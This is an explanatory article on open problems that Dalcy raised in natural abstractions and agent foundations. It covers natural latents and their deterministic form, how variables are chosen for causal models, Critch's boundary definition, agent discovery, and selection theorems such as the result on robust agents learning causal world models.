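# Dalcy's open problems in natural abstractions and agent foundations

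## What is a natural latent, and what did Dalcy find unclear or unproven about it?

Natural abstraction is the idea that the world itself favours certain summaries of its parts, so very different minds looking at the same thing end up with roughly the same concepts. It is part of agent foundations, the branch of AI alignment research that looks for mathematical accounts of what agents, goals and concepts are. Dalcy writes about both on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this work first appears. In 2024 Dalcy's profile page read "Aspiring alignment researcher with a keen interest in agent foundations". Most of Dalcy's open problems come from short texts, either questions under other people's posts or notes that Dalcy marked as first thoughts. They range from how to define a concept to selection theorems, which show that systems selected for good performance must have some particular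 property.

In July 2024 Dalcy worked through the post that set out the mathematics of natural latents and understood the main theorems, but got stuck on several of the underlying concepts. A reply cleared up some of the confusion. In 2025 the researchers who developed the theory ran into serious problems closely related to two of the same concepts.

### The idea and its vocabulary

The standard example is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities. According to John Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), chaos soon wipes out everything the observer knew except the conserved quantities, which are the total energy, the number of particles and the volume. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to predict the gas from these same quantities. Wentworth, who has led much of this research, hopes that something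 similar holds for trees, cars and electronic circuits. This is the natural abstraction hypothesis. The evidence for it so far is suggestive, but doesn't guarantee that any particular concept will carry over from one mind to another. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, and separately trained neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations.

A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that isn't observed directly but that a model uses to explain observations. For example, the unknown bias of a die is a latent that helps explain its rolls. A Bayes net is a directed graph without cycles whose arrows show how a joint probability distribution factorises. For instance, the graph X₁ ← Λ → X₂ stands for the equation P[Λ, X₁, X₂] = P[Λ] P[X₁|Λ] P[X₂|Λ], which means that once you know Λ, learning X₁ doesn't help you predict X₂.

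Mutual information measures this kind of help. The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits needed to specify X, and the mutual information I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) is the same reduction when Z is already known. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z.

A natural latent over two observables X₁ and X₂ is a latent Λ that meets two conditions:

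- Mediation: I(X₁;X₂|Λ) ≈ 0. Everything the two observables have in common runs through Λ.
- Redundancy: I(Λ;X₂|X₁) ≈ 0 and I(Λ;X₁|X₂) ≈ 0. Either observable alone gives you all the information about Λ that the pair would.

The two conditions pull in opposite directions. Mediation fails if Λ contains too little, and redundancy fails if it contains too much.

### Two pairs of bits

Let X₁ consist of a fair bit S and noise N₁, let X₂ consist of the same bit S and independent noise N₂, and let Λ = S. Given S, only the independent noises remain, so the mediation error is zero. S can be determined exactly from either X₁ or X₂, so the redundancy errors are zero too. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) uses a drawing example with the same structure. Alice draws green and purple lines, and Bob copies only the green ones and adds purple lines of his own. The green lines are the natural latent between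 the two pictures.

Now let X₁ and X₂ be single fair bits that agree 90% of the time. Once X₁ is known, X₂ has a 10% chance of differing from it and so has 0.469 bits of entropy left, which means the two share 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Neither a copy of X₁ nor a constant is close to being a natural latent Λ. The copy satisfies mediation perfectly, but someone who sees only X₂ still lacks 0.469 bits about Λ. The constant satisfies redundancy trivially, but its mediation error is the full 0.531 bits.

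This pair has no exact natural latent. In *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) show that two variables have an exact natural latent if and only if they are independent given some feature that can be determined with certainty from either one alone. Because the bits agree only 90% of the time, every combination of values can occur, so the only such feature is a constant, and conditioning on a constant leaves the bits dependent.

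With more than two observables, redundancy comes in a weak and a strong form. Weak redundancy means that you can leave out any one observable and still recover Λ from the others, as you can estimate a die's bias from any 999 of 1,000 rolls. Strong redundancy means that each observable is enough on its own, as any small chunk of a gas in equilibrium is enough to read off the temperature. (Dalcy had noticed a related complication on the same profile page: equivalent definitions of mutual information come apart once there are more than two variables.)

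The conditions matter because they relate the latent variables of two minds with different models. Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ can be determined from either observable alone. Then Λ determines Λ′, because any information that both observables contain must also be in Λ. The result's main practical merit is that it still holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately met. In one example from the paper, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Given the second batch, 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain about the median of the first, so at most about 0.12 bits remain given the coin's bias.

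Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each uses a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses. The converse also holds. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each trivially mediates. So for Alice's latent to be guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, it must be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is redundancy. All this assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, which is a separate problem.

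### Dalcy's questions

On 18 July 2024, Dalcy commented on *Natural Latents: The Math*, which Wentworth and David Lorell posted at the end of 2023. The post defines a latent Λ by P[Λ|X], its distribution given the observations X, but the post's graphs factorise the other way, through P[Λ] and P[X|Λ]. Dalcy first asked whether a latent could be defined either way.

The answer from the authors' side was that the world determines P[X], the distribution of the observations, and two agents who have both learned to predict well will agree on it. Only P[Λ|X] can be chosen. The factorised form is a compact way to write the result and the sensible one to compute with, but whoever uses it has to make sure that it still yields the right P[X].

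Dalcy then asked about the "standard form" of a latent, which the post writes as Λ* = (x ↦ P[X=x|Λ]). To Dalcy this looked more like a likelihood function than a conditional distribution, and it was unclear how a function could be a latent. It can be one because each value of Λ* is a whole table, which lists the probability of every possible observation given the value of Λ. Suppose one model of a die uses the bias as its latent, and another uses the bias together with an irrelevant coin toss. The toss changes nothing in the table, so both latents have the same standard form. The reply did not explain this, and instead advised ignoring the standard form because the authors had largely stopped using it.

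Dalcy had the most trouble with resampling. In the post, this means replacing Λ with a fresh draw from P[Λ|X], made independently of any other latent Λ′ under discussion. Dalcy objected that a graph like X₁ ← Λ → X₂ does not contain Λ′, and asked what the redrawing could change. Dalcy also asked whether the theory implicitly assumed that all possible latents share one joint distribution.

The reply conceded that Dalcy's second question was partly justified. Two agents give you P[X], P[Λ|X] and P[Λ′|X], but these do not determine how Λ and Λ′ relate to each other. For example, each latent might include a coin toss unrelated to X. The three distributions do not show whether it is the same toss or two different ones, and if it is the same, the latents share information that never came from the world. The fresh draw removes this ambiguity because it has the same relation to X as Λ had, but can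 be linked to Λ′ only through X. The reply still called the manoeuvre "still a bit fishy conceptually", because it is unclear whose beliefs the joint distribution describes. Dalcy answered that the explanation was very clarifying.

According to the post, a natural latent in standard form is always approximately a deterministic function of X. Finally, Dalcy asked where the proof of this was and how the claim differed from the "universal natural latent conjecture" further down the page.

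The reply didn't cite a proof of the claim, but for two observables in the exact case the proof takes two lines. By mediation, P[X₁|Λ] = P[X₁|Λ,X₂], since X₂ adds nothing once Λ is known. By redundancy, P[X₁|Λ,X₂] = P[X₁|X₂], since Λ adds nothing once X₂ is known. So P[X₁|Λ] = P[X₁|X₂], and likewise with the observables swapped. X alone is therefore enough to calculate the table of probabilities that makes up the standard form. The conjecture is instead about a random draw from that table.

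### Redrawing the observations

Each observable in the draw is sampled from its distribution given all the others. For two observables, X₁′ is sampled from P[X₁|X₂] and X₂′ from P[X₂|X₁]. The universal natural latent conjecture is that if X has any approximate natural latent, then X′ = (X₁′, X₂′) is one too, though possibly with larger errors. The idea grew out of an older thought experiment in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, which repeatedly discards one genome from a large collection and resamples it given the others. This process preserves only the information that is repeated across many genomes.

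The conjecture holds exactly in the shared-bit example. Redrawing X₁ from X₂ preserves S and replaces N₁ with fresh noise N₁′. Redrawing X₂ from X₁ likewise preserves S and replaces N₂ with N₂′, so X′ consists of S, N₁′ and N₂′. Mediation holds because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X′. Redundancy holds because X₁ already determines S, and X₂ gives no information about the fresh noise.

The random draw matters because, without it, the latent for a die would be the exact frequencies of all 1,000 rolls. Anyone who has those frequencies and 999 of the rolls can work out the last roll by subtraction, so neither condition holds. Adding a little noise to the latent hides this detail.

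One commenter thought that a contrived set of 100 numbers, rerolled until their sum left a remainder of 0 or 1, was a counterexample to the conjecture. The reply was that no natural latent exists in that case, so the conjecture does not apply. Dalcy had also asked whether a newer post, most likely *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024), helped with a proof and whether it needed strong redundancy. The reply confirmed that the post proves the conjecture for three or more variables and that the proof needs strong redundancy. The weakly redundant case was open, and the authors had mostly stopped working with weak redundancy. They later worked on a question about two variables, where weak and strong redundancy coincide, so that work does not resolve the weakly redundant case.

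### Must a natural latent be a function of what one observes?

In the shared-bit example, X′ is natural but is not a function of X, because it contains fresh noise. The conditions in the 2023 post allow such latents, which Wentworth and Lorell later called "stochastic". In *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024), they introduced a stricter kind, for which the entropies H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) must both be near zero. The 2025 paper uses the strict definition throughout. The loose one gave weaker guarantees of translation, because if Alice's latent contains a private coin toss, Bob cannot reconstruct it.

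The stricter, deterministic definition doesn't exclude any real cases when a latent is exactly natural, because you can remove the noise and keep the shared feature. It is much harder to say whether this holds for approximate latents. In April 2025 the authors offered a $500 bounty for a proof that whenever a good stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one about as good also exists.

Let Λ be a noisy vote of the bits that agree 90% of the time. When the bits agree, Λ takes their common value with probability 0.95, and when they disagree, it is a coin toss. The errors, in bits, are as follows.

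| Latent | Mediation | Redundancy, X₁ alone | Redundancy, X₂ alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Copy of X₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Noisy vote | 0.079 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.27 |

No function of the two bits has a total below 0.469, so randomness lowers the total by a factor of about 1.7 in this example. The bounty was for determining whether that factor could grow without limit.

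In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They first resampled Λ from X₂ alone, so that one redundancy condition held perfectly. Among such latents, they chose one for which reducing any error would increase another. They then showed that its values fall into groups that can be merged without increasing any error, leaving a deterministic latent. The first step relied on a theorem from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), which was meant to limit how much resampling increases the error in the other redundancy condition.

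Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen set out to tighten the bound and found that the theorem was false. Its proof first shrank all the errors by making Λ blank most of the time, then replaced the usual measure of error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with a simpler formula that is accurate only when the ratios between the two distributions' probabilities are close to 1. Probabilities of 0.000001 and 0.000002 differ very little, but one is still twice the other, and the shrinking leaves such ratios unchanged. In their first counterexample, redrawing multiplied the error more than tenfold, and with Lorell's help they found cases where the factor has no upper limit. The authors soon put the chance of a fatal flaw in "a pretty big chunk of our theory" above 80%.

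They considered changing the error measure to count only mistakes about observations, not about the latent. Harwood and Gillen doubted that this was needed, and a commenter pointed out that it was useless for redundancy. Forcing a redundancy condition onto a model changes how Λ depends on X but leaves P[X] alone, so the new error would be zero for every latent. The authors agreed, but with some help from a language model they still proved a smaller theorem: if you force both redundancy conditions onto a distribution, one after the other, the resulting error is at most the sum of the errors from forcing each separately.

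The 2025 paper's theorems start from latents that are already deterministic, and their proofs don't depend on the failed step. Without that step, however, it is no longer certain that the strict definition covers everything the loose one did.

By January 2026 the conjecture looked true, but nobody had proved it. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Gillen searched by computer for pairs of variables on which the best deterministic latent does badly, and the worst ratio of total errors they found was about 1.82. They also had a simple upper bound on the deterministic error. Because a constant or a copy of either variable can always serve as the latent, the error never exceeds the smallest of I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂) and H(X₂|X₁). They hoped to show that the stochastic error can't be far below the same bound. A commenter gave a counterexample, essentially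 the shared-bit example, in which two strings of 2k bits agree on the first k and are independent after that. All three quantities equal k bits, which can be arbitrarily large, but the first k bits are a perfect natural latent.

The proof came on 11 August 2026, and the 2025 post now links to it at the top. So a good stochastic latent comes with a comparably good deterministic one. The errors have to be compared together, as the 90% bits again show. If Λ copies X₁ one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank, its mediation error is just below that of a constant, and its redundancy error is only 0.005 bits. A function of the bits that mediates as well can't be constant, so its redundancy errors add up to at least 0.469 bits.

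### What natural latents leave out

*The Plan − 2025 Update* describes natural latents as "a major foothold", arguably the only rigorous one so far, but by the end of 2025 Wentworth was already looking for the next one. One commenter disagreed with this assessment, arguing that the theory generalises from too few examples and lumps together things as different as a particular rigid object and the general concept of a tree.

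Wentworth's own list of gaps is fairly long. The mathematics settles which information has to pass between distant parts of a system, but it has little to offer on the form that information should take. It might pick out temperature and pressure as the variables that belong in a gas law without yielding the law. Nor does it explain why engineers and scientists so often describe systems with boxes joined by wires. (A commenter had a deflating suggestion: people can only follow a few interacting causes at once, so those are the only diagrams they bother to draw.)

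The last gap is in getting from the summary back to the details. Knowing a gas's temperature is not enough to generate a realistic arrangement of molecules for one small region. You would first need a realistic sample of the region's boundary, and Wentworth does not know how to get one.

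## How should the variables be chosen before looking for causes, boundaries or agents?

Alice and Bob could compare their latents only because they had already agreed to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. Methods for finding causes, boundaries and agents also need someone to supply the variables first, and Dalcy repeatedly returns to this problem when questioning these methods. In two questions posted in August 2024, Dalcy asked why the arrows in a statistical graph should have anything to do with causes, and where the variables in the graph come from.

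### From independence to arrows

A Bayes net only describes a probability distribution, while a causal model also predicts the effect of an intervention, i.e. setting a variable from outside. With two variables, you can't tell from the distribution which one is the cause, because P[A] P[B|A] and P[B] P[A|B] are equal. You can factorise the joint distribution of barometer readings and weather either way, but moving the barometer's needle by hand doesn't change the weather.

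A third variable sometimes helps determine the direction of causation, but not always. In the chain A→B→C, A and C are correlated but become independent once you know B. The reversed chain A←B←C and the fork A←B→C have the same pattern, so the data don't favour any of the three.

In the collider A→C←B, A and B are independent but can become dependent once you know C, which can't happen in a chain or fork. Suppose A and B are fair coins, and a bell C rings if at least one lands heads. The coins are independent, but once you know that the bell rang, A has a 2/3 chance of being heads, and this drops to 1/2 if you learn that B was heads too. If the graph has to match the independencies exactly, both arrows must point at the bell.

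Judea Pearl's book *Causality* turns this into a general method with two assumptions. Minimality means choosing the least expressive graph that can still represent the data. Stability means that some graph, called a perfect map, captures exactly the independencies in the data, so none of them is a numerical coincidence. Stability fails, for example, if the two coins are fair and the bell rings when they match. Any two of the three variables are then independent, so you could draw the collider with any of them in the middle. If both coins are slightly biased, the coincidence disappears and only the coins are independent of each other.

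In *Why do Minimal Bayes Nets often correspond to Causal Models of Reality?* (August 2024), Dalcy accepted that these assumptions determine many arrows, but asked what the arrows had to do with causation. A causal arrow should stand for a stable mechanism that you can change without disturbing the others. Pearl was aware of the gap, and conjectured that in most natural phenomena physical time agrees with at least one ordering of the variables that fits the statistics, perhaps because human language has settled on variables that make this true. Dalcy found this "pretty unsatisfying". The post's only reply asked what Dalcy meant by "recover" and "express".

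A commenter under *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal* made the same worry concrete by renaming the variables in the usual example, in which rain and a sprinkler make the ground wet. Rain becomes "tired", the sprinkler becomes "swimming" and wet becomes "camping". The numbers are just as plausible, but the graph with the fewest parameters now has tiredness and swimming causing camping. This is a good objection to relying on simplicity alone. It is weaker against stability, because a camping trip that causes both swimming and tiredness would normally make the two correlated, and some other effect would have to cancel that correlation exactly to keep them independent.

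Dalcy came closer to an answer that November, in *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl's Theory of Time*, by starting from the causes. Suppose each variable is computed from its direct causes and some independent noise. The graph of these mechanisms is then a valid Bayes net for the data, even if its arrows aren't read as causal. The causes therefore produce a pattern of independencies in the data, and Pearl's method is meant to recover the causes from that pattern. This explains why the arrows would be causal if the chosen variables have independent noise, but it gives no reason to expect independent noise in an arbitrary list of variables.

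### Pearl's theory of time

In the November note, labelled "Epistemic status: metaphysics", Dalcy tried to work out why some people regard Pearl's method as a theory of time. On Dalcy's reading, time is just the order in which the arrows of a perfect map arrange the variables, so the statistics determine which variables come first.

A commenter pointed out that the idea goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. The commenter also objected that independencies can't determine a temporal order, since the chain A→B→C and its reverse imply the same ones. Dalcy replied that this is true of chains but "not always the case". Two graphs imply the same independencies if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders in which two unconnected variables cause a third. If an arrow points the same way in every such graph, its direction can be inferred from the data.

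Slides by Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give an example of which causal arrows the statistics can determine. The season affects both the sprinkler and the rain, either of which makes the ground wet, and wet ground is slippery. The arrows from the sprinkler and the rain form a collider at "wet", which fixes their directions. The arrow from "wet" to "slippery" is also fixed, because reversing it would create a new collider and make slipperiness independent of rain. But the statistics don't determine the direction of either arrow from the season. They also fit a graph in which rain causes the season and the season turns on the sprinkler.

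So the method recovers three of the five arrows, and the commenter and Dalcy were both partly right. The commenter still doubted that the correlations in the actual universe are enough to recover its whole causal structure. In *As Time Goes By*, Glymour (2023) judges that Reichenbach's own attempt to connect probability with causal order failed, though it was well ahead of its time.

In his slides, Garrabrant credits Pearl with inferring temporal relationships "given a collection of variables". Factored space models, which grew out of Garrabrant's earlier finite factored sets, relax that condition. They treat the possible states of the world as combinations of independent factors. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors, and X counts as no later than Y if X's history is contained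 in Y's. As Dalcy explains, this order agrees with the arrows for the variables in a Bayes net, but it also covers every other variable you can define on the same space.

A noisy copy shows why the extra variables matter. Let X be a bit that equals 1 with probability 0.7, and let Y be a copy of X that is flipped 10% of the time. X and Y are correlated, but Pearl's method can't determine which comes first from those two variables alone.

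Now let F record whether X and Y differ, which requires no new data. F is independent of X, since the chance of a flip is 10% whatever the value of X. But F is not independent of Y, because X and Y differ 4.5% of the time when Y is 1 and 20.6% of the time when Y is 0. X can be worked out from Y and F together, so every factor in X's history must appear in the history of Y or of F. If the independence of X and F is structural, none of those factors can be in F's history, so they must all be in Y's, which makes X earlier than Y.

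This still depends on a version of stability. If X were a fair bit, F would also be independent of Y, and the same argument would imply that Y comes before X. "Earlier" also need not mean earlier in time. If Bob tells Alice half of what he knows, what Alice learns has a smaller history than what Bob knew, so it counts as earlier even though Alice learned it later.

### Where the variables come from

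Dalcy's other August post, *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, proposes an answer to the question in its title. Suppose researchers want to know whether cholesterol causes heart disease. They measure total cholesterol, the sum of low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), and change it through diet. Some studies find that raising it increases heart disease, and others find the opposite.

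The trouble is that "set cholesterol to 200" isn't a single intervention. One diet might produce 150 units of LDL and 50 of HDL, and another might produce 100 of each. In the example LDL is harmful and HDL is protective, so the two diets have different effects even though total cholesterol is the same. If the researchers use LDL and HDL as separate variables, the conflict goes away. (Dalcy took the example from a 2017 paper by Rubenstein and colleagues and had not checked the medicine.)

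A high-level variable is therefore a good choice if every low-level way of setting it to a given value has the same effect on whatever you want to predict, and if there is at least one way to carry out each high-level intervention. Rubenstein and colleagues formalize this test as a map between two causal models. Total cholesterol fails the test for heart disease, but could pass it for an illness that depends only on the total.

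The test compares one model with another, so the more detailed model needs justifying too. Dalcy noted that this "kind of feels like turtles all the way down", but thought that in practice the regress stops at a model people already trust, such as physics or the raw steps of a computation. That seems reasonable, but the test only helps once somebody has proposed a variable. Dalcy deliberately set aside the problem of finding good candidates in a practical amount of time.

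One commenter, who was working on the question with one of the 2017 paper's lead authors, thought the problem was one of the main reasons Pearl's framework probably won't be a good mathematical basis for agency. Another replied that the problem affects any statement of the form "if X were the case, Y would be the case", because X could be true in many possible worlds and there is no principled way to weight them. On this view, Pearl's notation hides the problem, and switching to another framework wouldn't remove it. The cholesterol example supports this, because "if cholesterol were 200" would still be ambiguous even if you described the two diets without a causal graph.

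### A boundary for a glider

The choice of variables also matters for boundaries. A boundary is the part of a system through which all information between its inside and its environment passes. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, proposed a definition that doesn't assume in advance where the boundary is. Dalcy's shortform page restates it as follows. Take the complete state of the world at each time step and re-describe it, without losing any information, as four parts:

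- V, the viscera, or inside;
- A, the active boundary, through which the inside acts on the environment;
- P, the passive boundary, through which the environment acts on the inside;
- E, the environment.

Infiltration is the information that gets in without passing through the boundary:

Infil(φ) = Agg_t I((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1}); E_t | V_t, A_t, P_t)

Here φ is a probability distribution over whole histories of the world, and Agg combines the values from all the time steps into one number. The formula measures how much the present environment would help you predict the next state of the inside and the active boundary if you already knew the present state of the inside and both boundaries. Exfiltration measures leaks in the other direction, and a good boundary makes both measures small.

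Infiltration can be small even when the inside receives a lot of information from the environment. Suppose the environment is a fresh fair bit at every step, P copies it, and V copies P one step later. The inside eventually receives every bit, but infiltration is zero because all of them came through P. If V copied the environment directly, infiltration would be one bit per step.

Dalcy thought that standard deep learning could put this into practice. One neural network would learn the division into four parts, and a second would learn to reverse it, to check that nothing is lost. Training would reduce estimates of infiltration and exfiltration. With the division fixed, another network would learn the system's policy, meaning how it acts given what reaches it.

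The proposed test used cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by a fixed local rule. It would compare a world containing only random debris with one containing gliders, which are patterns that hold together as they move. The gliders would be noise-resistant, like those found in Lenia, an automaton whose cells take continuous values rather than being on or off. The measures should be lower for the gliders. Dalcy also suggested scrambling the cells' positions by a fixed rule, so that the networks couldn't just pick out a block of neighbouring cells.

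Dalcy withdrew the proposal the same day because the result depends on φ, which somebody has to choose by hand. If every history contains a lone glider crossing an empty world, almost any division of that world will leak very little. Dalcy called this "accidental boundary-ness". The leaky example above shows the same effect. If V copies the environment directly in every case, infiltration is one bit when the environment is a fair bit, 0.081 bits when the environment equals 1 only 1% of the time, and zero when it never changes.

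A better φ would include histories in which the glider meets bullets or other patterns and survives, and give little weight to carefully arranged starting states in which everything dissolves into noise. Dalcy couldn't find a neutral way to separate these cases, although there might be one correct φ for the physical world that different minds would agree on. In a note marked as thinking while writing, Dalcy proposed that φ should follow from stable mechanisms in the world, such as a gun that fires in random directions or a scarce supply of food. You would start from a causal model of those mechanisms and test the boundary by intervening on them.

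This improves on picking histories directly and is more efficient, since you can use the causal model to decide which experiments to run. But it doesn't remove the choice completely, because Lenia's update rule determines what follows from any starting state but not which starting states occur. A gun in Lenia, for example, is itself a pattern that someone has to put there. When a commenter asked whether mutual information and causality might be linked, Dalcy hadn't found a unified treatment and guessed that informational and causal separation would need separate measures.

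Another commenter doubted the whole approach and saw little hope for a technical definition of boundaries that doesn't come out of game theory. The commenter thought even a game-theoretic definition would fail to protect much weaker parties, because strong agents have no strategic reason to respect them. Dalcy agreed that boundaries should eventually connect to game theory but, while "very unsure", thought the general concept could plausibly be defined somewhat independently of preferences. Critch's definition would be a first attempt at this.

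The commenter then distinguished actually caring about someone's autonomy from a norm that powerful agents adopt towards each other, and thought that only a learning process could convey that care. This is a strong objection to using Critch's formula to safeguard humanity, but it matters much less for Dalcy's narrower aim of detecting a glider, where nobody's autonomy is at stake.

### Finding agents

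Dalcy wanted to borrow interventions from the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues. It treats a system as an agent if the system would adapt its behaviour when its actions had different consequences. Dalcy liked that this rules out accidents. A rock might happen to fit the neck of a water bottle perfectly, but it won't change shape if you change the size of the neck.

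The algorithm runs experiments on a set of variables, works out the causal graph and looks for pairs of decisions and utilities. A decision variable has to respond to changes in the utility variable even after the experimenter cuts off everything the utility variable affects. Otherwise the utility variable may be only a means to something else the system is optimizing. On an actor-critic system, in which one component chooses actions and another learns to evaluate them, the algorithm correctly finds two agents.

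However, it finds them in a graph with a handful of convenient variables. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* points out that the raw record of the same training run has roughly one node for every parameter at every step. For a network with a million parameters trained for 100,000 steps, that is about 100 billion nodes, none labelled "action" or "reward". By Dalcy's test, the small graph is legitimate if every experiment on it corresponds to consistent experiments on the large one, but the test doesn't show how to find such a graph.

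Dalcy's clearest example is a Minecraft-like world, represented as a lattice in which each node records what is at one location. No single node is an agent, because agents move around and a node might record part of an agent at one moment and grass at the next. The algorithm needs variables that are functions of many nodes and follow the agent as it moves. An experimenter must also be able to translate an intervention on one of these variables into changes to actual blocks.

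Dalcy listed other problems with the algorithm. It assumes that agents switch to their best policy as soon as the environment changes, which leaves out learning. It also needs a division between ordinary variables and the mechanisms that govern them, and whether a trained network counts as an agent can depend on that division. A variable either passes or fails the test for agency, so the algorithm doesn't measure degrees of agency. Recovering a causal graph from many noisy variables also tends to work poorly in practice.

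Dalcy suspected that treating systems with strong boundaries as the basic candidates for agency would ease some of the difficulties. But after withdrawing the Lenia proposal, Dalcy wanted to use the kind of interventions that *Discovering Agents* uses to find boundaries. Each method would supply part of what the other lacks, but both would still need variables to start from.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is a later attempt to derive at least some of the variables. The aim is to find a whole collection of latents, each filed under the observables it helps reconstruct. A good collection lets you recover any group of observables by reading only a few more bits than the group contains. For the pair of observables that share a bit S and have separate noise, the best arrangement files S under both observables and each noise term under its own observable. S is also the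 natural latent, so the two theories agree in this case.

Natural latents and condensation can give different results with three observables. Suppose X₁ and X₂ share a bit S, X₂ and X₃ share a different bit T, and X₁ and X₃ share nothing. A latent that you can determine from each observable alone would have to be constant, and a constant can't explain the correlations, so there is no natural latent in the strongly redundant sense. Condensation handles this case by assigning S to the first pair and T to the second. But it still takes X₁, X₂ and X₃ as given, which in the Minecraft lattice would mean starting from the blocks.

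## Can a theorem show what is inside an agent, and not only how it behaves?

Even when the variables are settled and one of them records what an agent does, two agents can behave identically but work differently. For example, a machine that reports whether a die roll is even or odd could compute the remainder after dividing by two, or look up the answer in a list of six. Both methods give the same answers, so you can't tell from the answers which one the machine uses.

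Wentworth's programme in *Selection Theorems* (2021) aims at theorems about an agent's parts, such as a separate model of the world. In an October 2024 note labelled "literal shower thoughts", Dalcy observed that the standard examples don't show that an agent has such parts. The note distinguishes behavioural results, which constrain a system's inputs and outputs, from structural results, which constrain what happens inside it.

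### Agents with no insides

Coherence theorems show that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. If you watch enough of its bets, you can construct a utility function that fits them. But the agent need not contain that function or use it to make choices.

The usual defence of the axioms is a money-pump argument. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Starting with A, it pays a cent to swap A for C, another to swap C for B and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again and is three cents poorer.

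Dalcy questioned two assumptions behind these arguments. The first is that the agent has no memory. An agent that remembers paying to get rid of A could refuse to buy it back. The second is that the agent cares about some finely divisible resource, like money, so some price is always small enough for it to accept the trade. The first assumption already concerns what is inside the agent, because whether the pump works depends on what the agent stores.

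Like the coherence theorems, the good regulator theorem shows how an agent behaves but not what is inside it. A system S and a regulator R both respond to a variable X, and together they produce an outcome. If R makes the outcome as predictable as possible and has no unnecessary noise, its response depends only on S, even though it receives X. For example, let X be a die roll, S its parity, and the outcome whether R's answer matches S. A perfect regulator gives the same answer for 2, 4 and 6, but it could still be using a list with a separate answer for each roll.

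(Dalcy's summary has R minimising the entropy of S itself, which doesn't quite work. A heater that exactly cancels the weather keeps a room at a constant temperature while its own output varies, so its output is not a function of the room's temperature.)

Dalcy argued that these theorems represent the agent as a single node with an input and an output. Such a theorem can't establish anything about the agent's parts, because its model of the agent has none.

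### Reading a causal graph off an agent's choices

A more recent theorem comes much closer to world models. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that performs well across a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. In a first note on the paper, Dalcy described it as a result about agents' internal structure. By December 2024, after working through the proof, Dalcy thought the term "world model" was misleading.

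Dalcy's *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* (2024) explains the result. The world is a causal graph containing environment variables, a utility node U and a decision node D. The agent is a "policy oracle", which takes a description of an intervention on the environment and returns a rule for choosing D. Its regret is the gap between its expected utility and the best achievable. The theorem assumes that regret is at most δ for every allowed intervention.

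The allowed interventions change a variable's value by a fixed rule, for instance by shifting it or setting it to a constant. An experimenter can also choose between two such changes at random, and can hide some of the agent's usual inputs. There are two main assumptions:

- The decision affects utility only directly, without changing any environment variable that matters for utility.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.

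If δ is zero, for almost all such worlds the agent's answers determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable upstream of U. "Almost all" excludes numerical coincidences, such as two decisions having exactly the same expected utility.

The proof, which Dalcy explains in *Proof Explained for “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* (2024), finds the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the agent decides whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it gains 3 units if it rains and loses 1 if it doesn't. You know these payoffs but not the chance of rain, p. Without any intervention, the expected gain from carrying it is 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1.

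Now tell the agent that you will leave the weather alone with probability q and otherwise make it rain. The expected gain becomes

q(4p − 1) + 3(1 − q).

If p is 0.1, the agent carries the umbrella when q is small and leaves it at home when q is large. It switches at q = 5/6, where the gain is zero. You can find this point by testing the agent at many values of q, then solve the equation for p to get 0.1. The expected utility of each decision changes linearly with q, so as q increases, an optimal agent never returns to a decision it has abandoned.

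The same method works for causes of the weather. Suppose air pressure affects whether it rains. If you set the pressure to low, the agent switches at about q = 0.94, which implies a 20% chance of rain. If you set it to high, the agent switches at about 0.79, which implies a 5% chance. The difference shows that pressure influences rain. Since the overall chance of rain is 10%, pressure must be low a third of the time.

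The general proof works backwards from U in this way, one variable at a time. At each step the experimenter holds every variable off the path constant, which leaves one unknown probability to solve for. If the variable under study has many values, the experimenter first intervenes to reduce them to two.

An imperfect agent switches a little too early or too late. If its regret is at most 0.05 in the umbrella example, the estimate of p is off by at most about 1.5 percentage points. This is accurate enough to detect that pressure matters when the chances of rain are 5% and 20%, but not when they are 10% and 11%. So the approximate theorem recovers only part of the graph, and the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.

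Dalcy thought, with the caveat "Unless I'm mistaken", that the approximate proof also relied on three assumptions that the paper doesn't state. The agent's policies must almost always be deterministic, its regret must be small for every input and not just on average, and its switching points must be slightly shifted copies of the optimal ones. The last assumption is a real restriction, because an agent could alternate between the two decisions many times near the optimal switching point, where both are almost equally good, and still have low regret.

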